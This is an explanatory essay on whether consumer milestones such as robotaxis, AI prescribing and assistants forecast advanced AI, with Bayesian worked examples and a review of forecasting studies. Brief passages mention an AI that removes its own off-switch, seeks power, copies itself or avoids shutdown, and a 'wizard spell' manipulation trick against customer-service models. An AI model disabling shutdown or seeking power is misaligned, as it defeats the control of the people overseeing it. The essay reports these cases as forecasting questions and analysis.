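# Which Milestones in Consumer Technology Are Informative Leading Indicators of Advanced AI

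## Consumer milestones as warning signs of advanced AI

People often cite events in consumer technology when they argue about how close advanced AI is. Some see a driverless taxi, or a fake video that fools its viewers, and conclude that machines able to do most human work must be near. Others conclude that such machines must be far away as long as cars cannot drive themselves everywhere. Both inferences depend on assumptions about whether the consumer milestone or advanced AI comes first, and by how long, but people seldom state these assumptions.

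Oren Etzioni did. In February 2020 Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under the title "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". Coal miners used to take canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame the men, and Etzioni wanted developments in AI that would give the same kind of notice. He named four:

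- a program that formulates its own learning problems, which means deciding what to learn, collecting and labelling the data and acting on feedback;
- self-driving cars, once they drive at human level (a limited deployment would not count);
- AI doctors, able to interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues;
- limited versions of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 that a machine has reached human level when people cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

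The last warning sign would be an assistant able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. Three of the four warning signs are things an ordinary customer would encounter.

### Etzioni's argument and the replies to it

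Etzioni was responding to Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and other writers who think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could end human civilization. His argument has five steps.

1. AI is a long way from human level. Its successes are narrow, engineers construct each system separately, and the versatility of a five-year-old is decades off.
2. Before human-level AI arrives, canaries will collapse.
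3. None has collapsed.
4. When one does, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and to settle which lines AI must not cross.
5. So the danger can wait, and talk of it distracts from present problems such as AI's effect on employment or discrimination in credit scoring.

In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (Stanford HAI, October 2020), the transcript of a conversation with the philosopher John Etchemendy, Etzioni says he wants the canaries to be informative whether or not they collapse. A collapse would mean that AI is much closer than people thought, and if nothing happens, the danger remains hypothetical, decades or perhaps centuries away. By his account, no canary had collapsed by then, so in 2020 the list mainly offered reassurance. But a living canary is reassuring only to someone who is confident that it would die before the danger arrived. Miners had that confidence from experience,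 but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so there is no comparable experience to show that these milestones would come first.

A reply on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, makes much the same complaint. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the whole article and answers it passage by passage. Etzioni had contrasted his empirical question with other people's speculation; the LessWrong author objects that choosing canaries is itself a guess about which technologies will come in which order, and that Etzioni rests it on intuition, without even an analogy to the history of other technologies. (A year later Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for drawing such signs from experts.)

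Etzioni and the LessWrong author agree about the canaries more than the tone of the reply suggests. The LessWrong author grants that victories in games such as Go are weak evidence, that machines could not yet learn as people do, and that an AI doctor or a program that frames its own learning problems would mean human-level AI was not far away. They do disagree on a side issue, how much help the machines get. Etzioni compared machine learning to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents caught and chewed; the LessWrong author points to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on a large part of the Internet and very little else.

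This agreement creates a problem for step 4. Etzioni starts by asking what would alert people that superintelligence is "around the corner" and ends by promising them ample time. The LessWrong post questions how he can have both, and the objection seems right, because a sign that appears closer to human-level AI is more informative but leaves less time before it arrives.

What counts as "ample" also depends on how long the preparations take. Etzioni mentions off-switches and red lines as if they would take little time. The LessWrong author calls this naive and thinks the work might take many years. In the LessWrong discussion of a separate post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, one commenter adds that an off-switch is trivial to design for a system that ignores it, but quite hard for a system clever enough to know about the switch and remove it. The same commenter imagines a student who receives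 an assignment in August, due the next March, and puts it off until it snows. Snow is a weak sign that the deadline is getting nearer, and waiting for it does not get the assignment written.

Etzioni had also likened planning for an improbable catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of an eternal hell justifies belief in God however improbable God may be. The LessWrong reply answers that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon, even if small, is well above the chance of a house fire, and people insure their houses. The reply, written as COVID-19 was starting to spread, adds that by Etzioni's reasoning a government should give its disease-control agency no money for pandemics until a local outbreak is already growing fast.

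Etzioni has to be nearly certain of step 4 to conclude that the danger can wait. *New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander, 2020), the post that started the second discussion and first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what Etzioni seems to concede. One item is that people should worry a lot sooner if the interval between a canary's collapse and human-level AI is not ample. His conclusion therefore requires the chance of a short interval to be negligible, not just less likely than a long one. If that chance is one in five, a world that waits for a canary will be unprepared one time in five, even if every canary collapses in the order Etzioni expects. He could still say that early preparation draws too much effort away from present harms, but that is an argument about priorities and doesn't depend on canaries.

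### Milestones, indicators and lead time

A *milestone* is a stated event that either has or has not happened by a given date, such as a million driverless taxi rides in one day. "Self-driving cars" does not meet this definition, and "human-level driving" is only a little better because it doesn't specify which human or which roads. For example, one LessWrong commenter thought in 2020 that cars could probably already match a teenager who texts while driving.

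A *leading indicator* is something observable that changes before the outcome of interest, and a *lagging indicator* changes after it. Statistics on office employment would probably lag behind advanced AI, because employers need time to reorganise. *Lead time* is the time between a milestone and the outcome it is meant to predict. Etzioni leaves the full Turing test off his list because he thinks human-level AI will already be here when a machine passes, which leaves no lead time. Etchemendy disagreed, saying that the systems that had done well in such tests were obviously designed to mislead the questioner, for instance by changing the subject. Etzioni replied that a proper test would be careful and methodical, and that he would begin with the SAT, the American college admission exam, including its essays.

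Measuring a lead time requires an end point, which from here on is *advanced AI*, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work a person can do at a computer. Other writers prefer artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually meaning AI as capable as a person. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* explains why that end point is hard to identify. Building a nuclear weapon was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether the bomb had gone off, and its use changed the world at once. According to the essay, AGI has neither property. No particular threshold of capability matters more than the ones around it, and economic effects have to wait until firms and institutions adapt, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. A definition based on computer work partly avoids this problem, since one can at least try the tasks, but people can still disagree about when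 "most" became "nearly all".

### Advanced at what?

People who cite a product as a sign of advanced AI may have different outcomes in mind, and the same product can be a fair sign of one outcome but nearly useless for predicting another.

The first outcome to consider is remote work, the one specified in the definition above. Vercept, a company that Etzioni co-founded, makes an agent that looks at the user's screen, finds the buttons, reads the text and carries out the task. If a product like this could run a household's paperwork for a year without correction, that would be some evidence of AI that does remote work. It would be almost no evidence about whether a robot can clear the table after dinner, and not much more about whether AI can think of a better way to train AI.

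AI that automates AI research is a different target, and consumer products rarely do anything similar. The closest may be a tool that turns a customer's description of an app into working software, since so much AI research consists of writing and running code. Such a tool could become excellent while AI remained poor at other office work. Evidence from 2026 already shows roughly this split. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* has one heading for AI starting to build itself, which he qualifies with "maybe", and another for AI still struggling to run a business. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, treats self-improving AI as a serious possibility but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everybody out of work.

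Driverless cars belong with the third target, AI that handles the physical world, though people dispute how much they show even about that. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called driving a very limited task, because a car interacts with people and objects only by avoiding them. Another answered that rare cases make driving hard, since the system will always meet objects it cannot recognise and must decide how to respond to them. A third suggested that success might not reflect any advance in AI research. If current methods would work given 100 million hours of recorded driving, a company could spend five years collecting the recordings and end up with cars that drive themselves, without AI researchers being able to do anything they could not do before. A system could also do every job that people do at a computer without being able to steer a car, so robotaxis are at most indirect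 evidence of advanced AI as defined here.

Unless the target comes first, it is easy to choose it afterwards to suit whichever product has just succeeded or failed.

### Why people watch products

Consumer products are visible to the public. When a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco in November 2026, the video spread on social media within days, which seldom happens with a benchmark score. Product use can also be counted, sometimes by regulators. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Most adults also have some idea of what it takes to drive across town or talk with a friend, so they can compare the machine with themselves, while few can judge a proof or a training run.

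These advantages make consumer milestones observable in a way that AGI is not, which helps in deciding whether an event has happened. They do not show that the event tends to come before advanced AI, or by how long. A change in the count may not even reflect a change in the technology. On 11 November 2026, Waymo stopped selling freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, although its software was no worse than the day before. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that California had banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

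### Etzioni's canaries in late 2026

AI has now reached the conversation milestone, at least by the standard of the Alexa example. It was already making progress when Etzioni wrote. His trophy question is a Winograd schema, a sentence in which only common sense tells the reader what "it" refers to. A commenter on the LessWrong reply noted that GPT-2 had raised the best score on such sentences from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. By 2026, Etzioni had a different complaint. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he had grown so tired of carrying out ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it which of them worked for the other.

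Driving is harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. But Etzioni asked for human-level driving and warned about failures in atypical situations. California imposed its ban after three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the regulator said similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo says its construction-zone encounters on that freeway caused no injuries or collisions. Whether Waymo's fleet drives at human level depends on whether it is judged by crashes per mile or by how it handles unexpected situations, and Etzioni did not say which he meant.

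AI doctors exist in Utah on a very small scale. Early in 2026 the state began a program in which software from the company Doctronic renews doctors' prescriptions. The Associated Press described a wide medical debate over the program in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and by July the state's medical board wanted it halted, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). In October a second company, Nolla Health, let AI write first prescriptions, for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the software may choose among eight creams and gels, but no pills. A physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. After that, a physician must check at least a tenth of prescriptions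 each month.

This falls far short of the doctor Etzioni described, who interviews patients and consults colleagues. It is also a poor measure of what AI could do in a clinic, because the law limits what AI may do there. Utah had to suspend its rule that only a licensed person may prescribe. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a survey by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that states will let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to stay accountable.

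AI has met one of Etzioni's warning signs, conversation, and may have met two others, but he does not sound alarmed. He told GeekWire that AI agents are "still tools" and that reliability is "still a ways off", because an agent can save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He was talking about agents and not about his list, so he was not formally retracting it. Still, either conversation was a poorer sign than he thought in 2020, or AI's success at it should have alarmed him more than it seems to have.

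The remaining canary is a program that formulates its own learning problems. Etchemendy thought it the best of the four. The LessWrong author agreed that it would mean human-level AI was very close, and guessed in 2020 that such a program was probably more than ten years away. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. This is a forecast from an executive whose company is building such models. If it comes true, it will happen inside a laboratory, and customers will have to rely on the laboratory's account.

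## How to calculate what a milestone tells you

Etzioni's argument depends on how likely his canaries are to collapse before human-level AI arrives, and he gives no number for that. To calculate how informative a milestone is, you need both its probability if advanced AI is near and its probability if advanced AI is far off. It is easy to forget one of them. Suppose you are sure that household robots would be folding laundry in a world on the verge of advanced AI. If you are just as sure that they would be doing so in a world where advanced AI is thirty years away, then seeing one fold laundry is no evidence about how near advanced AI is.

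### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let A stand for the arrival of advanced AI within ten years, and M for a milestone reached by some earlier deadline. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of A once M has happened (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(A | M) = P(M | A) × P(A) / P(M)

The rule applies equally to the opposite case, in which advanced AI does not arrive within ten years:

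P(not A | M) = P(M | not A) × P(not A) / P(M)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(M):

P(A | M) / P(not A | M) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(M | A) / P(M | not A)]

The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the milestone if advanced AI is near divided by its probability if advanced AI is far off. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. If the deadline passes without the milestone, the same rule applies using the probabilities of a miss, and the ratio becomes (1 − P(M | A)) / (1 − P(M | not A)).

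This example uses two invented milestones, each with a deadline three years from now. In one, a million customers use a phone assistant to book entire holidays. In the other, an AI bookkeeper keeps the accounts of a thousand small firms for a year without human correction. The starting forecast for advanced AI within ten years is 30%, and all the probabilities are made up.

Suppose the probability that the holiday assistant appears by its deadline is 0.8 if advanced AI arrives within ten years and 0.6 if it does not. If the assistant appears in time, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A 30% forecast of advanced AI within ten years means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and multiplying by 1.33 raises them to 0.57. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so the new forecast is 0.57/1.57, or about 36%. If the deadline passes without a holiday assistant, the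 ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.21 and the forecast falls to about 18%.

The bookkeeper is harder to build. Suppose the probability of reaching this milestone is 0.5 if advanced AI arrives within ten years and 0.05 if it does not. Reaching it then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the odds to 4.3 and the forecast to about 81%. Missing it has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the forecast to about 18%.

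| | Holiday assistant | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if advanced AI arrives within ten years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability if it does not | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Overall probability of reaching the milestone | 0.66 | 0.185 |
| Likelihood ratio if reached | 1.33 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio if missed | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Forecast if reached (from 30%) | 36% | 81% |
| Forecast if missed (from 30%) | 18% | 18% |
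| Value of information (at most 0.21) | 0.008 | 0.059 |

The likelihood ratio does not depend on the starting forecast, so two people can agree about the strength of the evidence even if they disagree about advanced AI. Someone who started at 5% would end at about 34% after the bookkeeper succeeded, far below the other forecaster's 81%, but both forecasters would multiply their odds by ten. You can also multiply the ratios of several milestones, unless the milestones share a cause.

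Most of the uncertainty in the bookkeeper calculation comes from its smallest number, the probability of such a product in a world without advanced AI. If that probability is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 3.3, and success raises the forecast to 59% instead of 81%. For the holiday assistant, the same ten-point error, 0.7 instead of 0.6, changes the forecast from 36% to 33%. A milestone looks like strong evidence because somebody judged it very unlikely without advanced AI, and people can seldom tell a 5% chance from a 15% one.

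### When a miss teaches more than a hit

The overall probability of reaching the holiday milestone is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.66. Reaching it raises the forecast by 6.4 percentage points, and missing it lowers the forecast by 12.4. These changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.66 × 6.4 and 0.34 × 12.4 both come to 4.2. They have to cancel for any milestone, because a person who expected the evidence to raise the forecast on average should already have raised it.

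So the less likely result always moves the forecast further. A miss moves it more than a hit when the milestone was likelier than not, as with the holiday assistant. The bookkeeper had a probability of only 0.185, so a hit moves the forecast by 51 points and a miss by less than 12.

The more expected a milestone is, the less reaching it can raise a forecast. P(M | A) cannot exceed 1, so by Bayes' rule P(A | M) cannot exceed P(A) / P(M). If everyone gives a milestone a 95% chance, reaching it can raise a forecast of 30% to at most 31.6%. Anyone who has expected a product launch for years has already allowed for it, so the launch can attract a lot of attention and still be almost worthless as evidence, though its failure to appear would be far more informative.

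These rules apply to Etzioni's hope that his canaries would be informative whether or not they collapsed. The two invented milestones differ enormously as warnings, but missing either one lowers the forecast from 30% to about 18%. The size of that drop depends mainly on P(M | A), the chance that the milestone would come first if advanced AI were on its way. For the bookkeeper it is 0.5, so half the time that advanced AI arrives, the milestone doesn't come first. If it were 0.95, a miss would lower the forecast to about 2%. Etzioni needs a similarly high value for each canary, as does anyone who argues that advanced AI is far away because robotaxis haven't arrived.

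### The value of information

The likelihood ratio is what a forecaster needs after a result is in. Someone choosing which milestones to follow needs a number beforehand, and it has to take account of how likely each result is. The *value of information* of a milestone is how far learning the result is expected to move the forecast. Since the upward and downward movements cancel, a plain average would always be zero, so the usual remedy is to square them first:

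Value = P(M) × [P(A | M) − P(A)]² + P(not M) × [P(A | not M) − P(A)]²

For the holiday assistant this is 0.66 × 0.0636² + 0.34 × 0.1235², or about 0.008. For the bookkeeper it is 0.185 × 0.511² + 0.815 × 0.116², or about 0.059. An oracle that reveals whether advanced AI will arrive would have the largest possible value. It would move the forecast from 0.3 to 1 three times in ten and from 0.3 to 0 seven times in ten, which gives 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. The holiday assistant's value is about 4% of that and the bookkeeper's is about 28%. If the probabilities are right, learning the result will reduce the squared error of the forecast by these percentages on average.

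A milestone can have a low value of information because its probability hardly depends on whether advanced AI is near, or because one of its outcomes is nearly certain. Suppose a milestone has a probability of 0.98 if advanced AI is near and 0.95 if it is not. A miss would cut the forecast by half, from 30% to about 15%, but has only a 4% chance, so the value of information is about 0.001. A spectacular event that almost nobody expects also has a low value, because it is nearly certain not to happen.

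The calculation leaves out lead time, so a milestone that always arrived the week before advanced AI could still score very well. Setting the deadline well before the outcome, as in these examples, partly solves this.

### The conditional trees study

The hard part is finding probabilities good enough to use in the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute tried asking people for them. Its report, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether interviews with experts would yield more informative questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. The outcome it considered was human extinction rather than the arrival of advanced AI. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

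The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate forecasting. In an interview of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction, then proposed events that would raise it a lot (or occasionally lower it), each with at least a 10% chance of happening. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram with events as branching points and a revised probability at the end of each branch. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A separate team then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with stated deadlines, though it never finished wording a few of them.

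Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used these quick ratings, along with guesses about what experts would value, to choose a shorter list. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The researchers chose those ten mostly for the number of people who had taken part. Eleven experts also each rated a few randomly assigned questions.

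Nobody had to estimate a likelihood ratio. For each question c and the ultimate outcome U, participants gave P(U), P(c) and P(U | c), and the probability of U if c does not happen follows from those three. The institute's value of information also uses a different measure of movement from the squared one:

Value = P(c) × KL[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c), P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from p to q, it is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. The researchers divide the result by the maximum, the value of learning whether U will happen, and report a percentage. By this measure the holiday assistant scores about 3% and the bookkeeper about 22%, close to their squared scores of 4% and 28%. The two measures diverge when probabilities are tiny,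 because logarithms respond to proportional changes. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but adds almost nothing to the squared score.

The interview questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions with similar deadlines (p = .025, so a gap this large would occur about one time in forty if there were no real difference). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question.

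The table lists the superforecasters' top five questions, followed by others relevant to consumer technology or advanced AI itself. Scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over respondents.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
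| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, the subject of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A machine matches graduate students in a broad examination | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
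| AI makes purchases on its own at large scale | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| AI makes a full-length, high-quality film from a prompt | 2028 | 0.00% | not asked |

The product milestones scored poorly. The superforecasters gave AI a 43% chance of passing the Turing test by the deadline, so the result was very uncertain, but a pass would multiply the probability they gave to extinction by only 1.1 on average. Autonomous purchasing would count as achieved if, for example, products that make complex buying decisions on their own gained a million users. The superforecasters ranked it last among the interview questions, but the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030, though only four of them rated it.

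A Turing test or an AI-made film may still be informative about advanced AI despite this result. The examination question in the table describes something close to advanced AI itself, but the superforecasters scored it at 0.14% because they did not think that machines of that ability would make extinction much more or less likely. The same question would be among the best for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. Conversely, a panel of virologists could declare cheap extinction-level pathogens feasible without any advance in AI. The study's ranking therefore does not carry over to forecasts of advanced AI, but somebody could reuse its method by putting the same three questions to a panel with the arrival of advanced AI as U.

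### How far to trust the ratings

Even the best questions for 2030 left most of the uncertainty unresolved. The interview questions with that deadline scored 1.2% of the maximum on average, and their advantage over the platform questions looks large partly because the platform questions scored so close to zero. McCaslin and colleagues note that people on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, so a deliberate search for indicators should do better.

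The panel was also small enough for one person to alter the results. The question about AI shutting people out of money, votes or travel scored 3.55% mainly because one superforecaster's answers came to 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about half a percent. This person gave the event a probability of 0.5%, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this person's rating for that question, the average for all the interview questions resolving in 2030 would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, still well ahead of the platforms. The formula matters too, because the same three answers give 25% of the maximum on the logarithmic measure but only about 5% on the squared one. None of the differences between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant, so the order within the table deserves little weight.

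A more serious problem is that the superforecasters' own ratings were inconsistent. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their one-minute ratings and their 20-minute ratings two months later was only 0.03. All of them gave the question about deep learning revenue a value of zero in the quick round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. More time to think, two months of news and a few changes of wording may explain some of the difference. Ratings of the later questions were much steadier overall, mostly because of the question about a million deaths.

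Conditional probabilities are hard to give. Participants often began with answers in which P(U | c) multiplied by P(c) exceeded P(U), the ceiling described earlier, as if extinction together with a particular event were more probable than extinction overall. The survey software detected this and asked them to revise. Coherent answers can still be wrong, and these ratings are judgements about likelihoods that nobody has observed. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that forecasts this long-range, or conditional forecasts of any length, are accurate. They suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their forecasts change as much as they said they would. That would test the participants' consistency, but not whether the changes were justified, since the outcome lies as far off as 2100.

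### Forecasters who learn from different events

A panel's average can also hide differences in how its members interpret the same event. The institute examined this in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The outcome this time was an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

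The median sceptic's probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Several in that group said that events outside the project had changed their minds. The two groups seem to have understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 events before 2030 that might shift their forecasts, and the researchers turned the most promising into questions.

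The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a large rise in superforecasters' forecasts, and the concerned group from three out of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI do what its designers intend) halving their estimates of the risk. Such questions score well because an expert's change of mind would reflect whatever important news had arrived by then, but they are of little use as milestones because they don't specify what that news would be.

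Below these, the lists had nothing in common. The sceptics wanted to know about progress in lethal technologies, AI interfering in an election and developers having to shut down an AI that sought power. The concerned group wanted to know about a war between major powers, a solution to the alignment problem and tests showing that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The question about these tests was also one of the best for reducing the disagreement between the groups, but the researchers expected the answer to reduce it by only about 5%.

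The median member of each group gave several popular indicators a value of zero. One was average US economic growth of at least 4% a year up to 2030. Another required AI to write five published academic reviews and five apps that reached the top ten in Apple's app store. Participants spent at most ten minutes on these questions, and some were poorly worded, so a zero may partly reflect how the question was asked rather than the subject itself.

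Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish informative questions from "red flags", events that would cause great alarm but are very unlikely. If AI killed people in two separate incidents, with a large and increasing number of deaths, the median sceptic's forecast would jump from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this a probability of about 0.2%, so its value of information was close to zero. It would still make sense to have a plan for such an event, because a low value of information only means that waiting for the event is a poor way to learn.

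The same incidents would have lowered the concerned group's forecast instead. When its members had about an hour for the question, their median was 17% if the killings happened and 23% if they did not. Replying to a reader's question about the conditional trees results, the Forecasting Research Institute explained that concerned participants mostly expected such a disaster to make governments and the public take the danger seriously. But a ten-minute version of the question had produced a median of 37% if the killings happened, so the direction of the evidence changed even within this group.

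A likelihood ratio therefore always depends on someone's assumptions about how events are connected, and people with different assumptions can calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions. They may not differ as much about the arrival of advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about what such AI would do, and how soon.

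## How to define a milestone so that reaching it means something

A likelihood ratio needs a definite event. "AI can write a book" leaves open what sort of book and how much help the AI may have, so one forecaster could give it 95% and another 5% while both expect exactly the same things to happen. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from 2023 that first appeared on LessWrong in a more technical version, sets four tests for a milestone:

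- The wording is clear, and people can easily check whether the event has happened.
- The event matters, because it changes the economy or society or because it marks progress on an ability that AI still lacks.
- It bears directly on the question of interest, and not on an easier task that goes together with it only in humans.
- It has no *degenerate solution*, meaning a way to satisfy the wording without the ability that the milestone was meant to show.

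The outcome a milestone is meant to predict also needs a clear definition. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists many competing terms for it. One is "advanced AI", which the political scientist Allan Dafoe uses to mean systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Advanced AI in that sense has arguably already arrived, in which case no milestone can be a leading indicator of it.

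### Proxies and degenerate solutions

A *proxy* is an easily judged task that stands in for the ability one wants to know about. In the early days of computing, people used chess as a proxy for reasoning, which is hard to judge directly. Anyone can tell who won a game, and people seem to need reasoning to play well. But a program can play excellent chess without reasoning, by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions with rules of thumb, and such a program is no use for anything else.

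The bar exam, which American lawyers take before they may practise, was a proxy for practising law. According to *Toward Better AI Milestones*, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed it by memorising a massive library of training material, although it had no lasting memory, could not reason reliably at length and sometimes made up facts. GPT-4 therefore passed the exam while lacking abilities that lawyers need in their work.

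A law exam works for people partly because examiners can leave out abilities that every candidate has. They don't test whether a graduate can remember on Tuesday what a client said on Monday, because every graduate can. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) quotes Greg Burnham's more general point that academic tests predict practical success because the two are correlated in humans, and that we can't rely on the same correlations in AI.

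The 2023 essay therefore recommends real tasks with economic consequences. It notes that AI often beat expectations on artificial problems, while driverless cars kept falling short of them. But one real task can be a poor guide to another, as driving is to office work. Only two of the proposed milestones pass all the essay's tests, according to its author: a household chore and the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The Putnam is a timed exam with self-contained questions, so it seems to have the same weakness as the bar exam, unless the aim is to forecast competition mathematics.

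Proxies have been very useful for other purposes. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recalls that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet, and that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Benchmarks helped researchers find out which of two methods was better, which is a much smaller question than how near advanced AI is.

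Degenerate solutions can also spoil a milestone, even when the task is the right one. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, contains 120 pages of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations by a simple program called Racter. One passage reads, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." The milestone "first book by an AI" could have been declared met that year. But people took an interest in the book only because a computer had written it, and Racter had none of the abilities that an author normally needs.

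Any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" can be reached by a program with little ability. Programs have passed versions of the Turing test since the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. If the milestone is that an AI contributes to a public software project without supervision, a crude program that corrects spelling mistakes in the documentation would reach it.

The usual fix is to add exclusions. For new theorems and inventions, *Toward Better AI Milestones* rules out results that people publish only because an AI produced them. Its customer service milestone requires businesses to let a language model talk with an upset customer and decide on a refund, with no more supervision than human staff get. The model must read the customer's messages and make the decision itself, which excludes the statistical filters that card companies apply to suspicious payments.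 The essay gives the example of a customer who claims to be a wizard and says that a spell compels the model to pay, a trick that might have worked on the models of 2023. If businesses trusted AI with their money, that would be evidence that models had learned to resist such tricks. The milestone requires many businesses to do this because a single one might just be reckless.

The refund milestone depends on a specific ability that models lacked. The essay names four such abilities: long-term memory, exploratory work by trial and revision, creative insight, and robust reasoning. Without a list like this, a count of achievements can mislead. Its author has compared such counting to judging a robot athlete by the number of Olympic sports it has mastered. After skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming, the robot seems about to finish the list, even though it has never played in a team.

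### Rates instead of firsts

Suppose an AI succeeds at some task once in a thousand attempts. If users try it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The first success that someone posts online would then mainly reflect the number of attempts, because the success rate is still 0.1%.

This is why a continuous measure, such as a success rate, is usually better than a first occurrence. It is less sensitive to luck and stunts, and it gives new information every month. If the milestone is a million rides, a company that provides 990,000 and a company that provides 9,000 have both missed it, though the first came much closer. A first occurrence can still be informative if the task is too hard to do by accident. Even then, in the 2023 essay, discoveries count as strong evidence only once there are several in a variety of fields.

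A continuous measure needs sensible units. Lizka argues that most benchmark scores lack them, because a typical benchmark is a mix of different tasks and the score is the fraction completed. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 points has solved 60 more problems, but those problems may all be similar and the model may have learned just one new trick, so the size of the jump doesn't show how much better at mathematics it has become. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good Y* adds that a score of zero seldom means complete inability and a score of 100% seldom means mastery, so progress can appear to slow down just because scores are near the top of the scale.

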